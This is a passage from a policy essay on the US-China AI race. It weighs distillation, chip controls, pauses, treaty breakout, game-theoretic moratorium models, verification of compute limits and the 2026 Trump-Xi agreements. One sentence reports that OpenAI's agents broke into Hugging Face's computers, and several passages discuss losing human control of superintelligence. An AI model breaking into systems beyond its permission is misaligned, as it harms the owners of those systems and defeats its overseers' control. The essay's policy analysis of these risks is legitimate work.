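The same reasoning weakens the case for a sprint. Suppose the leader is seven months ahead and doubles its speed for six months. Its lead over an independent follower grows to 13 months of normal progress and stays there. Its lead over a wholly dependent follower also grows to 13 months, but is back to seven by the thirteenth month after the sprint begins. With a dependent follower, dangerous systems therefore arrive six months earlier in both countries, and the leader gains no lasting time for safety.

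China is probably closest to the third case. IFP estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 of the 13 months China should lose to its shortage of compute, though the evidence for this is scarce. In ChinaTalk's view, the total benefit of following is somewhat larger. For example, a follower can wait a few months and buy training data and practice tasks for much less than the leader paid. The newsletter post *America First* suggests that coordinated pacing by American companies would plausibly slow open models from other countries, but calls this speculation.

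American companies are trying to make copying harder. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering its models' hidden reasoning has fallen from 54% to under 1%. Blocking copying completely would also make China's progress independent of America's, so a pause would no longer slow it. But the leader would still have a larger lead after pausing. In the example, the third follower would fall 14 months behind, so a six-month pause would leave it eight months behind instead of four.

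The safeguards are unlikely to succeed completely, and Anthropic itself expects attackers to find ways around them. Hiding a model's reasoning also does little to protect its programming skills, because when the model edits files and runs tests on a customer's computer, the customer can record every step, and a rival can train on the steps that worked. Of the 16 million exchanges by Chinese companies that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026, about 13 million came from a MiniMax campaign that concentrated on this kind of programming. AI systems need these skills to do AI research, so a pause might slow Chinese progress most in the field where an intelligence explosion would begin.

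American companies could also keep training but release each model six months later. Chinese companies would then have older models to copy, and ChinaTalk expects the true gap to stay the same or even widen. This would protect the lead without slowing development.

### Opposite advice from the same facts

Aschenbrenner and Anthropic think American companies lose their lead mainly through preventable leaks, which is why Situational Awareness emphasizes security so heavily. Anthropic adds that tighter limits on chips would hinder distillation too, because a follower needs enough compute to distil effectively. It thinks the United States might be able to extend its lead from several months to 12 to 24 months if it acts soon. It also supports safety talks with Chinese experts, and expects them to go best when the American advantage is large.

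The critics doubt that any lead would last. Rendall and colleagues mention the view that espionage could make an advantage short-lived, and they expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely accessible hardware. Guarding a laboratory can't prevent this if others make the same discoveries. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also question whether the winner could dominate the losers. If a lead will soon disappear and may be worth little while it lasts, taking risks to get it is hard to justify. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence, would bring most of the benefits of racing at much lower risk.

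Part of this disagreement is about how much of China's progress depends on leaks. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow the United States, which is near the bottom of Anthropic's range. By IFP's figures, the United States would need about 170 times as much compute as China for compute alone to give it a two-year lead. So Anthropic is probably right that better protection could lengthen the lead considerably, but Aschenbrenner's two years would still be hard to reach.

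The value of chip controls also depends on when superintelligence arrives. According to Astral Codex Ten, China expects to need ten years to catch up in chip production. Controls could therefore matter a great deal if superintelligence arrives by 2030, but the critics' argument about cheap hardware becomes much stronger if it arrives in 2045.

Someone can also follow both kinds of advice. IFP wants Congress to protect American leadership in AI and the government to use its talks with China to develop guidelines for rapid AI progress and prepare ways to verify them. Parrack (2026) takes a similarly mixed position in Forethought's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, arguing that the American lead is "functionally illusory" if China can copy or steal most of it overnight. American laboratories are not on course to withstand attacks by a state. Racing ahead before securing them would mostly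 give thieves better models to steal, while a slower pace would give the laboratories time to improve their security.

### Many followers instead of one

At best, a lead over China protects the United States only from China. Other governments, criminals and terrorists can do harm with models that are a year or two old. CNAS, a Washington think tank, estimated some years ago that the cost of training a model to a given level of capability falls about 1,000-fold in five years, or roughly fourfold a year. At that rate, matching a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $63 million in two years and $1 million in five.

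Most people won't have to pay even that. CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* describes Moonshot's Kimi K3 as probably the most capable Chinese model, and it is free to download. Anyone with the parameters of such a model can remove its safeguards, and the developer can't take it back.

The number of actors matters because the least careful one may decide the outcome. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries. Suppose 72 groups eventually have a dangerous system, and each has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe with it. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one causes one is 1 − 0.99⁷², or slightly more than half. Halving the risk from the leading group would hardly change that probability.

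For this danger, the useful measure is how long defenders have a capability before it spreads. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model that is exceptionally good at hacking. Anthropic says the model helped Firefox's developers fix more security bugs in one month than they had in all of 2025. This is the clearest example so far of a leader using its head start for something other than extending its lead.

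Mythos Preview's head start was short. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* reports that Jie Tang, a co-founder of Zhipu, predicted in June that China would have a comparable model before the end of the year, about eight months after Mythos Preview. By one American developer's account, Zhipu came close to matching it on one important hacking skill after five months. How soon everyone else gets such a model depends partly on Beijing, which could let companies publish it or require them to keep it private.

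If defenders with access to the new model fix 8% of the remaining dangerous flaws in important software each month, they will have fixed 34% of the flaws after five months, 49% after eight and 86% after two years. If they fix 16% a month instead, they will have fixed 58% after five months. Doubling the speed of repairs therefore helps more than extending the lead from five months to eight. Governments could pay for faster repairs without making any model more capable.

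Software is also one of the easier things to defend, but even there, hospitals and power stations may take months to install a fix that a company can write in a day. Seven months is far too short to produce the new vaccines, factories and ventilation systems that protection against engineered diseases might require. In such cases, developers might have to keep the capability out of published models, or wait to build it until the defences exist.

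Rendall and colleagues also favour developing technology that helps defenders, though they say more research is needed on whether AI can be steered that way. Parrack is more optimistic about the United States. It has about nine times as much AI compute as China, so it could run several AI defenders for every Chinese attacker. If China used half its compute for research and one American laboratory matched that amount, the United States would have (9 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 17 times as much compute as China left for everything else. If four laboratories each matched it, the United States would have 14 times as much left. But an attacker needs to find only one weakness, and more AI defenders won't help a hospital that doesn't give them access to its computers.

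The need to prepare defences is not by itself a reason to race. Racing doesn't give defenders more time if the followers copy the leader, and it brings the danger forward for everyone. Anthropic answers that somebody will build these systems first, and that a Chinese company with a model like Mythos Preview would have given the Communist Party first use of it against American infrastructure. This is a good reason not to fall behind, but a leader already seven months ahead can give defenders early access without going any faster.

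### Whether compute would widen the gap again

Today's gap is small, but an intelligence explosion could widen it, because the country with more chips could run more AI researchers. Anthropic expects the country with more compute to develop better algorithms and then gain a lasting lead. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* forecasts the explosion for 2027–2028, when SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, would still be trying to catch up.

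More compute speeds up research less than proportionally, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack suggests that a leading American laboratory with 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart might do research 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. Each month, the leader would pull ahead by another 0.9 months of the follower's work. After a year, a seven-month lead would grow to about 18 months, or more if the leader's better models sped up its research further.

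If the follower stole the leader's best model and research methods, the gap would fall to zero and then start growing again at 0.9 months per month.

| Thefts during the year | Gap at the end of the year |
|---|---|
| None | 18 months |
| One, after six months | 5 months |
| Three, after three, six and nine months | 3 months |

A single theft therefore wouldn't permanently cancel an advantage in compute, but repeated thefts could keep the gap about as small as it is now, or smaller. A theft just before the first superintelligence might also leave the leader no time to recover.

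The leader could use the same advantage in compute to be more cautious. Parrack estimates that the American laboratory could match the Chinese one's research speed with 29% of its compute and use the rest for safety, security and customers. If it used twice as much compute for research as its rival, or 57% of its total, it would still be about 1.4 times as fast and its lead would grow. This is a stronger argument than Aschenbrenner's that a leader has room for safety work, because the leader wouldn't have to give up any of the months in its lead. It depends on good security, and on other American laboratories not using all their compute to race ahead.

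China could also pool its chips. If the United States had nine times as much compute as China but split it equally among four laboratories, each would have only 2.25 times as much as a single Chinese project. Assuming the same relationship between compute and speed, each would be about 1.5 times as fast as the Chinese project.

All these results depend on how much faster research goes with more compute, which nobody has measured well. With 3.5 times as much compute, research might go only 1.3 times as fast if Parrack's estimate is too high, or 2.7 times as fast if it is too low. Laboratories could measure this by giving similar teams different amounts of compute and comparing how quickly they improve the same model.

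Outsiders could watch the gap between American and Chinese models on private tests of AI research. If it keeps growing while the ratio of American to Chinese compute stays the same and copying gets no harder, compute is probably compounding. If it grows only after the United States blocks distillation or foreign data centres, China was probably relying on those routes. A Chinese model that suddenly improved more than its developer's compute could explain would suggest theft or a major discovery. If the developer then fell steadily behind, compute would matter as much as Anthropic thinks. If it kept up without stealing or copying again, even a large advantage in chips would not secure a lasting lead.

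## Whether an agreement could replace a lead

If chips and security can't give the United States a lead long enough to pause, it could try to gain that time through an agreement. Two governments that slowed down together could do years of safety work without either falling behind. Aschenbrenner considered the idea in 2024 and called it fanciful.

### The breakout argument

Aschenbrenner thinks governments will take the danger of superintelligence seriously only once they believe it is coming. By then they will also believe that a country a few months behind might stay behind forever. A treaty would forbid what each side most wanted to do. Even a government that meant to comply would worry that the other side was racing in secret, and that worry might make it cheat first. He adds that climate treaties, which should be far easier, have not gone well.

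Situational Awareness explains in a footnote why the nuclear treaties of the 1980s were stable. Each side kept thousands of warheads, so a superpower that hid 500 more would still have faced retaliation, and a small country with a few bombs could not have overwhelmed either superpower. It argues that agreements become unstable when they reduce weapons to very low levels or when technology is changing fast. If both superpowers had agreed to give up all their warheads, one that secretly kept 500 could have dictated terms to the other.

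One of his examples of a treaty that failed amid rapid change is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the battleships and aircraft carriers of five naval powers. Japan announced in 1934 that it would leave. But the treaty had lasted more than a decade by then, and the AI 2040 plan would delay superintelligence by about a decade.

How tempting breakout is depends on how far a cheat can get before the other side responds:

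head start = speed of the secret project × (months until detection + months until the other side is back at full speed).

Suppose there are no inspections, and a secret project runs at full speed for 12 months before the other country finds out. If that country needs two months to restart its own work, the cheating country gains 14 months. Now suppose inspectors account for most chips, so the secret project has only a tenth of the compute it would otherwise use. It would run at about 30% of full speed, by Parrack's estimate of how research speed depends on compute. If inspectors discover it after six months and the other country again needs two months to restart, the cheating country gains 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 months.

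A treaty can therefore miss some violations and still make cheating unattractive, as long as a 2.4-month lead isn't enough to win. Aschenbrenner's argument is strongest in the middle of an intelligence explosion, when he thinks such a short lead could be decisive. It is much weaker against an agreement that stops development well before then. His argument also assumes that superintelligence would bring dominance, which James Fearon and others doubt.

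### The offer from strength

Aschenbrenner wants an agreement with China once it is clear that the United States will win the race. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety rules and help keep dangerous technology from spreading.

An offer to China would be hard to time. If it comes while China still thinks it can win, China has little reason to accept. If it comes after the United States has gained a decisive advantage, China can't punish the Americans for breaking the agreement. In between, there may be a period when China knows it is losing but could still do the United States serious harm. In a fast intelligence explosion this period might last weeks, and neither government would know exactly when it began.

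The United States could make its promise easier to believe by delivering some of the benefits in advance, or by letting inspectors confirm that it was not building defences against China's nuclear missiles. But if it agreed not to threaten China's nuclear deterrent, that deterrent would limit what it could do with its victory. An offer that China could trust would therefore have to leave the United States without a decisive military advantage.

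A winner would also probably no longer want the deal. Trump said in September 2026 that he hadn't wanted to do anything with China about AI because the United States was leading. That June, his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). Officials who think this way will see a longer lead as something to protect. A winner might still need China's help to stop other countries and terrorists from building dangerous systems, and it would want to avoid a nuclear war. But both reasons for a deal would matter less if the winner could disarm its rivals and police the world alone.

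China might also resort to sabotage or a preventive attack before any offer came. Aschenbrenner hopes the offer would prevent this, so it would make sense to announce the terms now. China would then have years to see whether American behaviour matched the terms, but it could also use that time to catch up, which would leave the United States bargaining with a lead of months.

Anthropic takes a milder position. It expects safety talks with Chinese experts to go best when the American advantage is large, but it does not make winning a precondition for them. A comment by Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, gives this expectation some support. According to VOA, he said after the American and Chinese presidents met in September that China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, which complicates talks on cooperation. The failure of the Baruch Plan,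 which the United States proposed when it alone had atomic bombs, is evidence against Anthropic's expectation.

### When a moratorium serves both countries

Critics of a moratorium often say that each country would do better to race even if both would prefer that nobody did. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use game theory to find out when this is true. Their paper, which has not been through peer review, models a leader and a follower that each choose once between racing and pausing. Four variables determine what they do:

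- The capability gap, Δ, is how far ahead the leader is.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 (losing is as good as winning) to 1 (the winner takes everything).
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, is measured against the value of a safe victory.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, determines how reliably the more capable country wins.

A safe victory is worth 1 and a safe defeat 1 − W. A catastrophe is worth −C to both countries. A country that pauses takes no risk, while one that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. If both make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

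P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)).

Racing against a country that has paused is worth an extra 0.15 in capability. The follower will join a pause if

C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × P − 1.

The leader will pause even if the follower races when

C ≥ (0.85W / 0.15) × (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) × (1 − P) − 1.

With W = 1, σ = 0.1 and no gap, P is 0.5 and the first threshold is 6.67 × 0.777 × 0.5 − 1 = 1.6. The table shows what the formulas imply for longer leads, and converts capability into time by assuming that the 0.15 gained by racing equals six months.

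| Leader's advantage | Both race ("Preemption") | Leader pauses, follower races ("Subversion") | Either both race or both pause ("Trust") | Both pause ("Safe Harmony") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | C below 1.6 | Never | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| 4 months | Below 2.8 | Never | 2.8 to 4.3 | Above 4.3 |
| 8 months | Below 1.4 | 1.4 to 3.6 | Never | Above 3.6 |
| 12 months | Never | Below 3.9 | Never | Above 3.9 |

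A C of 4 means that loss of control is four times as far below defeat as defeat is below victory. Someone who valued a rival's safe victory at 0.8 in the earlier break-even calculation would have a C of 4, and someone who valued it at 0.2 would have a C of only 0.25. Two governments with a C of 0.25 would race unless one was far ahead.

The table only partly supports Anthropic's claim about bargaining from strength. If C is 4, two level countries might race or pause depending on whether they trust each other, whereas with a lead of eight months both pause. If C is 2, two level countries could agree to pause, but with a lead of four months both race, and with a lead of eight months the follower races while the leader waits. A follower has little chance of winning if it pauses, so it is more tempted to gamble on racing.

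Roussel and colleagues find that a smaller prize makes a moratorium easier to agree on. If the prize, W, falls from 1 to 0.7, two countries that are level in the race can agree to pause once C reaches 0.8 instead of 1.6. More uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence also helps, and doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the threshold to about 0.8. Convincing a government that superintelligence is close and would decide everything may therefore make it less willing to stop.

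The model's pause is more attractive than a real one would be, because it removes all risk and one of the countries still goes on to win safely. In a real moratorium, there might be no winner for decades, and stopping would not guarantee that anyone learned how to align a superintelligence. The model also assumes that the countries choose only once, that they consider a catastrophe equally bad, and that the race ends with the first superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues suggest relaxing these assumptions in later work. They treat the difficulty of verifying an agreement as a separate obstacle, so the model doesn't address Aschenbrenner's worry about secret breakout.

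They also argue that people increasingly fear losing control, which would raise C. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on risks from AI, published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until it has public support and scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. In the institute's polling, 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe. Two of the paper's co-authors work with the institute. The paper also counts President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety as a sign of growing official concern, though Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

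More evidence has appeared since the paper came out in May 2026. In July, employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", two months before Amodei's essay of almost the same name. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in an essay that it was "hard to imagine" humans keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared Wang's essay and called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence.

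Most of these people are Americans outside the executive branch. The model depends on both governments fearing a catastrophe. If only the American government feared one, it might pause while China raced. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, made a similar objection to the October 2025 statement, arguing that a pause by the United States alone would give China an enormous advantage. The objection doesn't apply to a pause that both countries keep and can verify.

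### What inspectors would have to find

One of the most detailed treaty drafts is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher, David Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the size of training runs and restricts dangerous research. Members would ban training runs that use more than a trillion trillion (10²⁴) arithmetic operations and monitor runs above a hundredth of that. They would also have to register and monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

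These limits are very strict. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-5 took 66 times as many operations as the treaty would allow. Even DeepSeek's V3, known for its low training cost, took roughly four times the limit.

The limit on clusters is low because even a small cluster could reach the compute cap if it ran for long enough. If each H100 performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, 16 of them would reach the cap in about five years and 750 would reach it in 39 days. At $25,000 each, 16 chips cost $400,000, so the rule would affect universities and small companies as well as the leading laboratories.

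Inspectors would find the largest clusters easily. A data centre with 100,000 H100s might draw 140 megawatts, as much as a small city, and it needs cooling equipment that satellites can see. A cluster of 10,000 would draw only about 14 megawatts and could pass for an ordinary factory, but it could still repeat GPT-5's training in a little over six months.

To find clusters of that size, inspectors would have to track the chips. This is feasible for new chips, because few companies can make the most advanced ones or the equipment for producing them. It is harder for chips that customers already own. American prosecutors say smugglers diverted $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. If each chip with its share of the server cost $40,000, those servers would have held more than 60,000 chips.

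Even if inspectors knew where the chips were, they would still need to find out what the chips were being used for. A data centre could serve customers by day and train a forbidden model at night. Inspectors could require records of the work and rerun a sample to check them, or limit the connections between chips so that a large group couldn't train one model together. But much of today's training consists of a model attempting problems and learning from the results, which looks a lot like ordinary use. The owners would also fear that inspectors might steal their models.

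Algorithmic progress is the hardest to detect. Aschenbrenner believes that someone could explain the essentials of a leading model in an hour-long call, which satellites could not detect. The draft treaty therefore bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make violations harder to detect. Governments would have to enforce this ban mainly by watching and interviewing researchers and protecting whistle-blowers. This might work for a few thousand specialists who need large experiments to test their ideas. But the ban would restrict scientific freedom far more than rules about chips do, and it would be much harder to enforce once AI systems could do the research themselves.

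The treaty can't do without some such ban, because better algorithms would gradually defeat a fixed limit on operations.

| Yearly improvement in training efficiency | Time until a model as capable as GPT-5 fits under the cap |
|---|---|
| 6-fold | 2.3 years |
| 3-fold | 3.8 years |
| 1.5-fold | 10.3 years |

The first two rates fall within researchers' estimates for recent years. If the ban slowed progress to the third rate, the limits would hold for about a decade. Otherwise governments would have to keep lowering them and inspect smaller and smaller clusters. Scher and his co-authors think their agreement would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it now. They concede that new methods could weaken it and that governments do not yet have the political will.

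The same inspections would protect the United States better than China. If the United States joined an agreement while seven months ahead and China gained 2.4 months by cheating, the United States would still lead by 4.6 months. If the United States cheated equally well, China would fall 9.4 months behind. The United States can therefore tolerate less reliable inspections and has less reason than China to refuse a treaty for fear of cheating. China would need either better inspections or compensation, such as access to chips.

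### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

No such treaty is under negotiation. The American and Chinese governments have begun with the much smaller task of warning each other when something goes wrong.

After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, their governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting dangerous incidents. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China welcomed the dialogue as an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026).

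Paul Triolo told VOA that for the channel to work, both governments would first have to require their own AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on which incidents to share, and employ technical staff to handle the reports. He suggested that the channel could be used, for example, when an autonomous agent broke into computers in either country, as OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shut down a hospital. Triolo added that the channel would last only if both sides could protect the sensitive information they shared.

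On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the two countries expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also quotes his warning that the countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the chip controls again.

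Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi said that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination on its risks and make sure that it always stays under human control. The account does not mention the dialogue, the incident channel or any new commitment on AI. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough, and adds that earlier that week China had threatened countermeasures against the new chip restrictions.

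The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had also agreed that AI must not launch major military operations without human involvement. This would go further than the statement President Biden and Xi made in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. However, no written statement released after the talks included the agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. An inspector would find it very hard to tell whether an officer had really made a decision or only approved a machine's recommendation.

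Bessent also said that the agreement would not affect the competition for AI supremacy. He called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

Trump went further than Bessent. He told reporters that AI "may be too super" and that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails". In September he had been reluctant to add any. According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), he did not say what the guardrails would be or when the two governments would negotiate them. He made the announcement amid growing technology outages in the United States, which had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. The American lead was about as long in November as in September, so the outages are a more likely reason for his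 change of tone than the lead. AI companies also mostly paused after something had gone wrong.

| Subject | Status in late November 2026 | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue | Agreed in September | Whether it will ever discuss limits on development |
| Incident channel | Agreed in September | What to report, who handles it, and domestic reporting rules |
| Humans in military decisions | Agreed orally, according to Bessent | What counts as a major operation, and how to check |
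| Exchange of testing methods | Expected by Bessent | What each side would reveal |
| Joint guardrails | Announced by Trump | Everything except the name |
| Limits on training or chips | Not agreed | Whether either government wants them |

None of this would slow either country down. McGuire said that September's modest results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow, so Trump's guardrails, if they are put in place, would go beyond what McGuire expected.

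The next opportunity for an agreement is the G20 summit in Miami in December, where Trump and Xi are expected to meet, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that "as long as you and I are in charge" there would never be a problem. But he has about two years left in office, and a moratorium would have to bind his successors. Domestic rules requiring companies to report incidents could outlast both presidents. They would also get each government used to checking its own laboratories, and it would need that practice before it could promise another country anything about them.
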